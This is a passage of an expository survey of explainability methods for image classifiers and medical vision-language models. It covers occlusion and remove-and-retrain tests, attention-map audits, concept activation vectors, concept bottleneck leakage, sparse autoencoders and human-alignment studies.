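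ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 720/720 = 0

A radiologist would find this heatmap sensible because it peaks on the heart, but its ranking of the patches is unrelated to the measured effects. Moving the pacemaker patch to the top of that ranking would raise ρ to 0.52.

The two negative effects can be ranked by their signed values or by their absolute values. Hiding the bottom right patch made the model more confident, so that patch was evidence against its answer. It ranks last by signed value, but by absolute value it ties with the patch to its left, because hiding either one changed the margin by 0.2. A heatmap of evidence for the answer should use signed values, and a heatmap of influence in either direction should use absolute values.

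Occlusion also underestimates the importance of evidence that appears in several places. Zech and colleagues' network could recognise the hospital from most individual regions of an X-ray, so hiding any one of them might have changed its output very little.

### Altered images and the training data

Deletion, insertion and occlusion tests are all open to the objection that they use images unlike any in the training data. For example, if a grey square over the heart in an X-ray lowers the model's score, the square may have hidden evidence the model uses, or the model may respond erratically to unfamiliar images.

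Hooker and colleagues responded with Remove and Retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They remove the pixels that a heatmap method ranks highest from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with such gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input when it is tested. If accuracy falls further than after random removal, the removed pixels held information about the label. Hooker and colleagues repeat this at several levels of removal, with five training runs for each method and level, which takes a lot of computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still ranks ROAR among the more defensible measures of faithfulness.

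Retraining solves one problem, but as *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) points out, the test then evaluates the retrained network instead of the original one that the explanation was supposed to describe. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the accuracy the retrained network can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images. If the original network did not use the lungs and the retrained one learns to, accuracy can stay high even though the heatmap correctly described the original.

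The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label. If a heatmap exactly covers a goldfish and the experimenter blackens those pixels, a new network can learn to recognise the fish-shaped hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that several groups found this kind of leak when they filled removed pixels with a fixed value.

Experimenters can also keep the original model and add controls. They can hide a region of the same size elsewhere, to see how much hiding any region of that size disturbs the model, or change what fills the hidden region. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) blackened pixels by default, but the trends in their results stayed the same when they used blur or noise. The altered images are still abnormal, but these controls can rule out the simplest explanation for a change in the score.

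### Attention maps compared with occlusion

*Attention Without Grounding*, by Binesh Sadanandan and Vahid Behzadan of the University of New Haven, applies these tests to the attention maps of medical vision-language models. They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, in its base form and in two fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning was meant to make the model answer consistently when a question is rephrased. One version adjusted only layers 15 to 19, and the other adjusted all 34. They also tested LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent-2-3b, which specialize in chest X-rays, and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers served as positive controls.

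Two of the audit's three parts compared heatmaps with radiologists' boxes and outlines, and found that at most 22% of heatmap mass fell inside the outlines. The other part used patch occlusion. The researchers divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, filled each patch with grey in turn, and correlated the change in the model's margin with its attention to that patch. They used an 8 × 8 grid for Qwen3-VL to save memory.

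| Model, on PadChest X-rays | Correlation of attention with occlusion effect | Share of attention inside the radiologist's box | Share of occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, base | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

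The confidence intervals all exclude zero, but the correlations are small. They mean that attention gives almost no indication of where the evidence is, not that it reliably points away from it. For MedGemma, a larger share of the occlusion effect than of the attention fell inside the radiologists' boxes. The model therefore depended on the marked region more than its attention map suggested, and a radiologist who saw the map would have underrated the model.

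LLaVA-RAD is the only model whose attention correlates positively with the effects of occlusion, but it hardly uses the image, so those effects are very small. The tiny share of the effect inside the boxes would not be enough to show that the model hardly uses the image, since a model could also rely on real evidence outside them. A correlation between a heatmap and occlusion effects is informative only if the model uses the image.

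Other heatmap methods did no better on MedGemma. Raw attention had a correlation of −0.263 with absolute effects for the base model, and Integrated Gradients had −0.276. RISE, which covers random parts of the image, produced nearly uniform maps and a correlation of 0.01. Changing the fill colour did not produce a positive correlation either.

On VinDr-CXR, another collection of X-rays with radiologists' boxes, the correlations between attention and occlusion were positive, at +0.061 for the base model and +0.061 and +0.053 for the tuned ones. Attention and occlusion were nearly unrelated on both datasets, but the results don't consistently show that they are opposed.

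The researchers could not access the relevant attention weights in CheXagent, so they hid the region the radiologist had boxed and compared the result with hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference in margin was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568, rising to 0.692 when they blurred the region instead of greying it out. At least on some data, then, a model's answer can depend on the region a radiologist marks, even when no heatmap is available to show it.

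The controls are weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. For one of the two classifiers, only 20.9% of the heatmap's mass fell inside the outlines, which is also below 22%. On the insertion measure, the same classifier's map scored 0.690 and a random map scored 0.666. The paper calls this gap of 0.024 a real effect, but the largest gap for the vision-language models was the same size. The paper also reports no occlusion correlation for the classifiers, so it is unclear how high a good heatmap would score on this grid. The near-zero correlations are still strong evidence against using these attention maps as explanations, but they do not show how much better another kind of model would do.

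### Answers that do not need the image

There are other cases like LLaVA-RAD. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five took both images and text, two received only the question, and one was a classifier that used only image features. For questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers kept the question but swapped in another patient's X-ray, once where the correct answer stayed the same and once where it was reversed.

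A system that reads the X-ray should keep its answer when the X-ray is swapped for one with the same label, and change it when the new one has the opposite label. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, so neither swap changed its answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it did not, so its changes did not follow the label. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and the image-only classifier used the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the label changed.

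Accuracy alone did not show these differences. MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an image, answered 55.3% of all questions correctly and outscored LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On a subset in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it usually answered yes. On questions whose correct answer depended on the image, Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on "yes" and "no" cases) was 10.4 percentage points higher than MedGemma's.

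Removing the image is a less reliable test. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal systems that used the image gave only "no" answers to questions about findings. Their accuracy then depended on how many of the correct answers were "no", and did not measure how they read an X-ray.

The researchers also blackened the region that a radiologist had marked as evidence. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. Blackening an equally large rectangle at a matched position elsewhere changed 15.3%, 9.6% and 13.5%, respectively, so most of Qwen's changes may have been reactions to a black rectangle anywhere in the image. The low figures do not prove that the models ignored the evidence, because the rest of the image often contains enough to decide. When two radiologists read X-rays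 altered in this way, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other only 13.3%.

### Written rationales

Lotfinia and colleagues tested answers, not written explanations, but their results can rule out some explanations. Suppose LLaVA-Med answered yes to a question about an enlarged heart and added that the heart shadow was wide. The shadow might be wide, but that could not be the reason for the answer, because the model gave the same answer to every X-ray in this test. When a system that does use the image keeps its answer after the X-ray is replaced, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the new X-ray or misread it.

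The same interventions can test a rationale. If the rationale cites a wide heart shadow, the experimenter can substitute an X-ray with a narrow heart and see whether the answer and the cited reason both change. If the answer stays the same while the rationale now describes a narrow heart, the heart's width did not decide the answer. If both stay the same, the rationale does not describe the new image. A change in both is consistent with a faithful rationale but does not prove that the rationale is faithful, because another patient's X-ray also differs in many other ways. An X-ray edited to change only the heart would be a better test.

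Checking a rationale for medical errors is easier, but it doesn't test whether the rationale describes how the model reached its answer. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, on clinical image challenges. More than a third of its correct answers came with a flawed rationale, and most of the flaws were in its understanding of the image. An expert who reads only the text can't tell whether a flawed rationale is faithful. The model may have reasoned as the rationale describes and reached the right answer by luck, or it may have chosen the answer on other grounds and then produced a faulty justification.

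Other work has found that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, reveals only part of the model's reliance on the image and the text. A developer who wants to know whether a model used an X-ray therefore has to change the X-ray and see whether the answer changes, even if the reasoning mentions the X-ray.

It is unclear how far this extends to the newest proprietary models. Lotfinia and colleagues and *Attention Without Grounding* tested open models, many of them small, and models evidently differ. In another study that Lotfinia and colleagues describe, replacing the image with a blank lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Italian medical questions by 27.9%, compared with 2.4% to 8.5% for three other models. Because that study removed the image, part of the difference may reflect what each model answers by default without one.

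### Building the explanation into the model

All of these tests check an explanation after someone has produced it. An alternative is to design the network so that its own computation yields the explanation. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, do this by changing the basic operation of a neuron. An ordinary neuron multiplies its input x by weights w, and the result depends on the lengths of both and on the angle between them:

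w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x,w)

A B-cos neuron fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

B-cos(x;w) = ‖x‖ |cos(x,w)|ᴮ × sign(cos(x,w))

With B = 2, an input of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.81, and one with a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09. Squaring the cosine makes the better match nine times as strong as the other, instead of three times. During training, the network can produce high scores only if its weights come to resemble patterns in the images.

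Each unit in a B-cos network computes |cos(x,w)|ᴮ⁻¹ multiplied by w·x. For a given image, the first factor is a fixed number, so each layer acts as a table of weights. Multiplying the tables of all layers together gives a single table W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x. Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Many ordinary networks allow a similar summary, but their weights usually look like noise to a person, while the B-cos design makes the weights resemble the object.

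Böhle and colleagues tested the maps on grids of nine images from different classes, measuring how much of the positive contribution for each class fell on the correct image. The built-in maps came close to a perfect score and beat Grad-CAM, LIME and the other methods they tried. Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 74.4% to 73.3% for DenseNet-121 and from 77.3% to 75.4% for an Inception network, and longer training closed the gap for DenseNet-121. The networks took up to 60% more time to train and run. Some of the networks' internal units responded to watermarks, which a developer would want to know even though no person would cite a watermark as evidence of what a photograph shows.

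Even when the contributions sum exactly to the score, a contribution of 0.5 from one pixel does not mean that the score would fall by 0.5 without that pixel. The weights in W(x) depend on the image, so changing one pixel can change the weights of all the others.

In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) set a stricter standard. They call an explanation "aligned" if the model itself computes it, the prediction follows from it by a simple operation, and it refers only to features that people can interpret. "Aligned" here does not mean that the explanation agrees with people. B-cos networks do not meet this standard because they multiply the pixels by weights in the first layer, and the single table of weights appears only after someone collapses all the later layers.

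Their own design, PiNets, moves the multiplication to the end. One part of the network condenses the image into internal features, and a decoder expands these into a coefficient for every pixel. These coefficients are the heatmap. To make its prediction, the model multiplies each coefficient by its pixel and adds up the products, with an optional constant and scale.

Even this guarantee does not make the map meaningful. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect triangles in simple drawings. With a crude decoder, the network classified the drawings accurately, but its maps located the triangles hardly better than chance. Its early layers had already determined the answer, and the later coefficients added up to the right total regardless of their position in the image. These maps were aligned by definition but useless to a reader. A decoder that preserved the image's layout produced much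 better maps, which matched or exceeded Grad-CAM's, though training took about twice as long. The other experiment mapped floods in satellite images, so it is still unclear how useful the design is for photographs and medical scans. The part of the network that chooses the coefficients is also still a black box.

### Matching the map to the question

Even a faithful heatmap may miss the contrast that a user has in mind. When a classifier labels a photograph "husky", one user may ask why the label is "husky" and another why it is "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". Elisha and colleagues sort such questions by reference frame (the class alone or a comparison with an alternative) and by granularity (a single class, such as husky, or a group, such as dog).

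| | Single class | Group |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| Comparison | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a dog and not a cat? |

Questions can also mix the levels, as in "Why a husky and not another dog?" Standard deletion scores follow only the probability of the predicted class, so they can't test a comparison. Elisha and colleagues therefore propose four measures, one for each kind of comparison they consider and one for groups without a comparison. For the husky and the shih-tzu, their score hides increasing shares of the highlighted pixels, from 10% to 90%, and follows

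f(shih-tzu) − f(husky)

where f is the probability that the classifier assigns. The score is high if hiding the evidence turns the classifier towards "shih-tzu".

Suppose one map highlights the whole dog, and hiding the dog lowers "husky" to 0.10 and "shih-tzu" to 0.02. Another map highlights the coat pattern and the blue eyes, and hiding those features leaves "husky" at 0.20 but raises "shih-tzu" to 0.50. The first map does better on the deletion measure, since 0.10 is lower than 0.20, but the second does better on the comparative score, at 0.30 against −0.08, because only that map shows what separates the two breeds.

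Elisha and colleagues applied their measures to ten combinations of heatmap method and model type, adapting some methods to produce comparative maps. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines evidence from several layers, scored 25.07 on the comparison between two classes. Grad-CAM scored 22.64, SHAP 15.91 and Integrated Gradients 13.48. The ordinary deletion measure gave the same ranking except that SHAP and Integrated Gradients swapped places, so the new scores did not change the choice of method. They are more useful for checking that a map addresses the comparison a user has in mind.

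The paper also infers from its higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes. That inference is weak because each measure uses a different formula and the scores are not on the same scale.

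## Comparing what models learn with human concepts

As the glaucoma classifier showed, a heatmap can mark the right region without showing which property of it mattered. If a map highlights a bird's head, the classifier may have responded to the head's colour, its shape or the beak, and the map would look the same in each case. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) tested heatmaps with users and found that the maps helped reveal biases in simple settings but were of little help in complex ones.

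People can struggle to tell from a heatmap even which part of an image mattered more to a network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed at the bottom. They asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether the photograph or the caption mattered more to the network. People were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

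Concepts are another way to describe what a model has learned. A user can supply examples of a concept and test whether a trained model responds to it, a developer can build a model around a list of named concepts, or an algorithm can extract features that people then try to name.

### Testing a concept that the user chooses

Kim and colleagues' method is called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score, a user takes these steps:

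1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough in one of the paper's tests.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v.
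4. For each zebra photograph, check whether moving the activations slightly along v raises the zebra score.
5. Compute the share of zebra photographs for which it does.

Step 4 uses the gradient of the class score h with respect to the layer's activations a:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Suppose the layer has only two activations, v is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2). Then S = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, so more "stripedness" raises the zebra score for this photograph. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score counts a tiny rise the same as a large one, so 0.8 does not mean that stripes supply 80% of the zebra score.

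Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a direction for dots, even though it had scored highly for zebras at one layer.

On two widely used ImageNet classifiers, TCAV confirmed that red mattered to "fire engine" and stripes to "zebra". It also linked the concept "female" to the class "apron", although the networks had not been trained on gender labels. The captioned photographs provided a check against a known answer, because a network that stays accurate when the captions are removed must have relied on the photographs themselves. The TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy.

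The paper also applies TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on the 0 to 4 scale doctors use. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1. Her proposal for changing the model is specific, but it came from one doctor and would require retraining on her feedback.

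A concept in TCAV can be misnamed, because the user chooses the name but the direction represents whatever sets the example pictures apart. When Kim and colleagues learned a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, apparently because the "CEO" direction represented suits or ties.

### Predicting through named concepts

TCAV also depends on the network having learned the concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary networks often represent human concepts poorly. Linear classifiers that read bird attributes from an ordinary network's activations were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for networks trained to predict those attributes.

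A concept bottleneck model predicts the named concepts first and then computes its output from them alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g turns the image x into a list of concept values, and the function f turns that list into the output ŷ. For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can set that value to zero, and f recomputes the severity. She can also make this change to check whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the spur.

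Koh and colleagues trained such a model in three ways and compared each with a standard network. The knee results are root mean square errors, which give the typical error, measured in grades. The bird results are the share of photographs for which the model chose the wrong species out of 200.

| Training | How the two parts learn | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separately, with f learning from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
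| Sequential | g first, then f from g's predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Together, on a weighted sum of concept and output errors | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | Without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the X-rays. The researchers also pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The jointly trained bottleneck did better on this test, with an error of 48.2% compared with 62.7% for the standard network. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute such as black wings appears against many backgrounds and is less tied to any one of them.

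Koh and colleagues simulated a user who corrects a model's concepts and always knows their true values. Correcting just two concepts reduced error on the knee task from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but this required correcting several groups of attributes, and the standard joint model did not benefit. One knee model got slightly worse when given the true concepts. Its training had put too little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, so its concept of a bone spur did not quite match a radiologist's.

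Results in real use would probably be worse than these figures. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part, the simulated user made no mistakes, and the bird labels assumed that all birds of a species share the same attributes. A trial would be needed to find out whether a doctor would notice the wrong concept and correct it in time.

### When concepts carry other information

The formula guarantees that the output depends only on the concept values, but a value can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.94 for blackbirds. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the value for "young" carries the name of a basketball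 team, which helps the model predict "male". Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower the model's accuracy.

The usual definition uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. The concept leaks information about the label if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

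A concept can leak information about another concept in the same way. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the average excess for four designs, with one training run each. The excess was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.108 for ProbCBM, a variant with richer concept representations. It was 0.002 for ECBM, because ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that the concepts explain the output.

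One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round each concept's score to yes or no before passing it to f. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.94, but also legitimate information about the model's confidence.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against trying to remove all leakage, because people can rarely list every concept a task requires and a model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. He trained bird classifiers with 22 attributes instead of the 112 that Koh and colleagues used. A model with almost no leakage classified 47.6% of the photographs correctly. A hybrid with 500 extra, unnamed features classified 73.3% correctly and predicted the 22 attributes about as well.

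Corrections often don't change such hybrids' predictions, because f can rely entirely on the unnamed features. Espinosa Zarlenga added a training penalty for errors the model makes after all its named concepts are set to their true values. The hybrid then responded well to corrections. He also compared the five features with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five with the low-leakage model, but only 2.0 when trained without the penalty. Two low-leakage models from different training runs shared 4.5.

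This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly, but the explanation is still incomplete. A user of the low-leakage model can see all the values that determine the output, whereas the hybrid's additional 26 percentage points of accuracy come from information the user cannot see. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial and argues that a partial explanation of an accurate model is worth more than a fuller one of a poor model. That argument is persuasive for someone who wants to correct the model's mistakes, but less so for someone checking for shortcuts, because a shortcut could be among the 500 unnamed features.

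Replacing a model's concept values with false ones can reveal how much it relies on its named concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares the gain in accuracy from true concept values with the loss from false ones. If false values hardly change the output, the model must be getting its answer another way.

### Finding features without preset names

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network represents more features than it has units, so each feature is a direction spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate these directions without needing a list of concepts.

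Let x be the vision model's internal representation of an image. The autoencoder converts it into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

z = σ(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero. In the basic version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

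The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features. Suppose λ is 0.1. One solution has a reconstruction error of 0.20 and uses a single feature with value 2, for a total of 0.20 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.40. Another has an error of 0.10 but uses features with values 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 0.10 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.50, so training favours the first. Other versions keep the K largest features and set the rest to zero.

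Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most and trying to say what they have in common. The training objective does not reward features that people can name, so researchers have to test whether people can name them.

Early results from applying sparse autoencoders to vision models were encouraging. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied them to image encoders, a vision-language model and an image generator, and used the features it found to steer the generated pictures. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), a small study of an aircraft classifier, found several features that corresponded to recognizable parts of aircraft. Sharma also suppressed selected features to test whether the classifier's scores depended on them. Some features still mixed several meanings,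 and their locations were coarse.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with attributes that people had annotated. An attribute can be split across several features. Suppose ten birds have a striped belly, one feature is active for five of them, another is active for four of the others, and neither is active for any other bird. The features' F₁ scores, which combine precision and coverage, are 0.67 and 0.57. Together they cover nine of the ten birds and score 0.95. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each attribute with a small group of features, adding one at a time as long as the score improves.

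A good match may still be a coincidence. If most striped birds in the dataset sit on branches, a feature for branches will match "striped". Klotz and colleagues therefore generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. If the matches are right, this change should switch on the features matched with "striped" and switch off those matched with "plain".

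Autoencoders with more features matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to actual changes in the image, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number. Part of the better match is luck, since having more features makes a chance match more likely. Even untrained autoencoders match the annotations to some degree. Of the measures the researchers examined, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

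Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, scored autoencoder features by how well a written description of each feature predicts its activations. They divided images into patches and had a model caption each patch. A language model read the captions and patch activations from five images that strongly activated a feature, then proposed a description of the feature. A language model then used the description to predict the activations in ten other images, half of them random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and the researchers validated it in a user study. The standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, correlated neither with this score nor with one another, so a developer who picks an autoencoder by one of these measures can't assume that people will understand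 its features.

### Whether people recognize the features

A more direct test is to ask people to predict what activates a unit. In a common design, participants see some images that strongly activate the unit and others that do not. They then see two new images and choose the one they think activates it more. They don't have to name the feature, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

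*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) used this design to test whether people understand the units of larger and more modern models better. Increasing the size of the model or dataset did not make units easier to understand, nor did changing the architecture or training method. The study covers only individual units, and a model may spread a feature over many of them, a case that sparse autoencoders are meant to handle. The study also predates current models, but it undermines the assumption that better models will use more human concepts without further effort.

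*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier's output with one heatmap for each concept, such as "yellow beak". GPT-4o, a language model, first proposes visual concepts for each class, and a segmentation program looks for them in the images. For each concept that the program finds often enough, ConEx computes a direction as in TCAV, but by subtracting the average activations of other image segments from the average for segments that show the concept. It locates the concept in a new image by comparing the network's activations with this direction. It then weights the concept by blanking out its region and measuring the fraction of the class probability that is lost. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the weight is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

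In the user study, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted. They had to pick the matching concept among five candidates from the same class, each represented by example images.

| Method | Correct choices | Concepts that participants found recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE, which groups similar image segments | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD, which extracts concepts from the network's features | 34.3% | 62.3% |

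Participants could choose up to three candidates or none, so 20% is not the right baseline for guessing. The ranking is still clear, and it is not very surprising. ConEx starts with phrases from GPT-4o and keeps only those that a program can find in pictures, while the other two methods take whatever groups the network's features form. ConEx's concepts are easier to recognize because it never considers any that GPT-4o did not put into words.

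A participant who picks the right candidate shows only that the concept is coherent. Elisha and colleagues test separately whether the classifier relied on it, and ConEx scored best among the methods they compared on deletion and insertion. However, blanking out a yellow beak removes both its colour and its shape, so the weight for "yellow beak" cannot show whether a red beak would have worked just as well. An edited image like those of Klotz and colleagues could show this.

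### How concepts relate to one another

A model may learn features that people recognize but organize them differently than people do. Psychologists use the odd-one-out task to study how people organize concepts. A participant sees three pictures and removes the one that fits least. Given a tomato, a cucumber and a fire engine, most people would presumably remove the fire engine.

A vision model can do the same task if a researcher uses its internal representations to compute how similar each pair of pictures is. The model removes the picture that is not in the most similar pair. If the similarity is 0.6 for the tomato and the fire engine, 0.4 for the tomato and the cucumber, and 0.1 for the cucumber and the fire engine, the model removes the cucumber, which groups the pictures by colour. The share of triplets on which the model and people agree is a measure of representational alignment,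 and random guessing would give one third.

A single percentage does not show why people and a model agree or disagree. Given a tomato, a strawberry and a blue bus, grouping by colour and grouping by kind both put the tomato with the strawberry. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner et al., 2025) therefore extracted the dimensions that best accounted for the choices of people and of an image classifier. People's choices depended mostly on what things are, such as whether they are animals or food, while the classifier's depended more on visual properties. Many of the classifier's dimensions looked easy to interpret on their own, but comparing them directly with the human dimensions revealed substantial differences. A researcher who names a feature from its top few images can easily miss such differences.

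Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to reduce the mismatch between model and human concepts. They trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments, then used its representations to fine-tune other vision models. The fine-tuned models agreed better with people on both fine and broad distinctions, and generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of images. This suggests that the way people organize concepts includes something useful that models don't learn from ordinary training. Matching human similarity judgments does not explain any particular output, however, since a model that does so can still classify an X-ray by the hospital's marker.

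Abstraction alignment, which Boggust and colleagues introduced in *Abstraction Alignment* (2025), looks at a model's confusions instead. It requires a hierarchy that people have written down, such as one in which robins and sparrows are birds and trucks are vehicles. The method places the model's probabilities on the lowest level and adds them up for each higher category. It then checks how much of the model's uncertainty disappears on the way up, using the entropy

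H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose one model gives a picture a probability of 0.5 for "robin" and 0.5 for "sparrow". Its entropy is 1 bit at the level of species but 0 one level up, because the probability of "bird" is 1. The uncertainty is only between classes that the human hierarchy groups together. Another model gives 0.5 for "robin" and 0.5 for "truck". Its entropy is 1 bit both for the individual classes and at the level of birds and vehicles. If the picture shows a robin, accuracy does not distinguish the two models, although most people would find the second one's predictions much stranger.

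The result depends on the human hierarchy used for comparison. People who see a blurred shape in the sky may be unsure whether it is a bird or an aeroplane, which look alike but are far apart in most hierarchies. In Boggust and colleagues' evaluations with experts, some mismatches pointed to possible improvements in the human hierarchy, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model is wrong.

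### When people have no word for a feature

Most of these methods need words. A concept bottleneck needs labelled attributes, ConEx needs phrases from GPT-4o, and Chiaburu and colleagues' score needs captions. Suppose a retina classifier relies on a slight irregularity in the blood vessels that accompanies disease but that no doctor has described. The bottleneck would either leave it out and lose accuracy, or let it leak into a concept with another name. ConEx's phrases would not include it. In the captioning test, a sparse autoencoder might isolate it perfectly and still score badly, because no caption would mention it. Each method would show poor agreement with people because people have no word for the irregularity.

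It is hard to say how common such features are. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models built on automatically generated concept lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so the lists must lack some information that the images contain. But people may have names for the missing information. In his own experiment, the list of 22 attributes left out 90 other named attributes. Some of the missing information may also be shortcuts, such as the background, which an ordinary bird classifier can use. Koh and colleagues' experiment showed how much accuracy a network can lose when the backgrounds change.

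A developer who finds a feature that nobody can name therefore has to determine whether it is real, and the best test is to change the conditions. The vessel irregularity is less likely to be a shortcut if it still predicts disease in patients from other hospitals, photographed with other cameras. If it no longer does, a doctor's inability to name it was a useful warning.

People can also learn to recognize a feature before they have a word for it. TCAV defines a concept by example pictures, so a doctor could collect images that show the irregularity and test the classifier's sensitivity to it. The two-image task doesn't require names either. If doctors can reliably pick the image that activates the feature, they have learned to recognize something they could look for and eventually name. Kim and colleagues suggest that when a network outperforms people, its concepts might help them improve.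 If doctors cannot pick the right image even after seeing many examples, the feature may still be valid, but an explanation that refers to it will not help them check the diagnosis.

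## Asking people to rate explanations and to predict the model

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and a heatmap highlights the animal's face. A researcher can measure the map's plausibility by asking people whether it convinces them. To measure one kind of usefulness, the researcher can show people several photographs with maps and labels, then ask what the classifier will call a new photograph. Most people would probably find the map convincing, but if the classifier actually relies on the snow behind the animal, they will mispredict its label for a husky in the snow.

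### A large study of ratings

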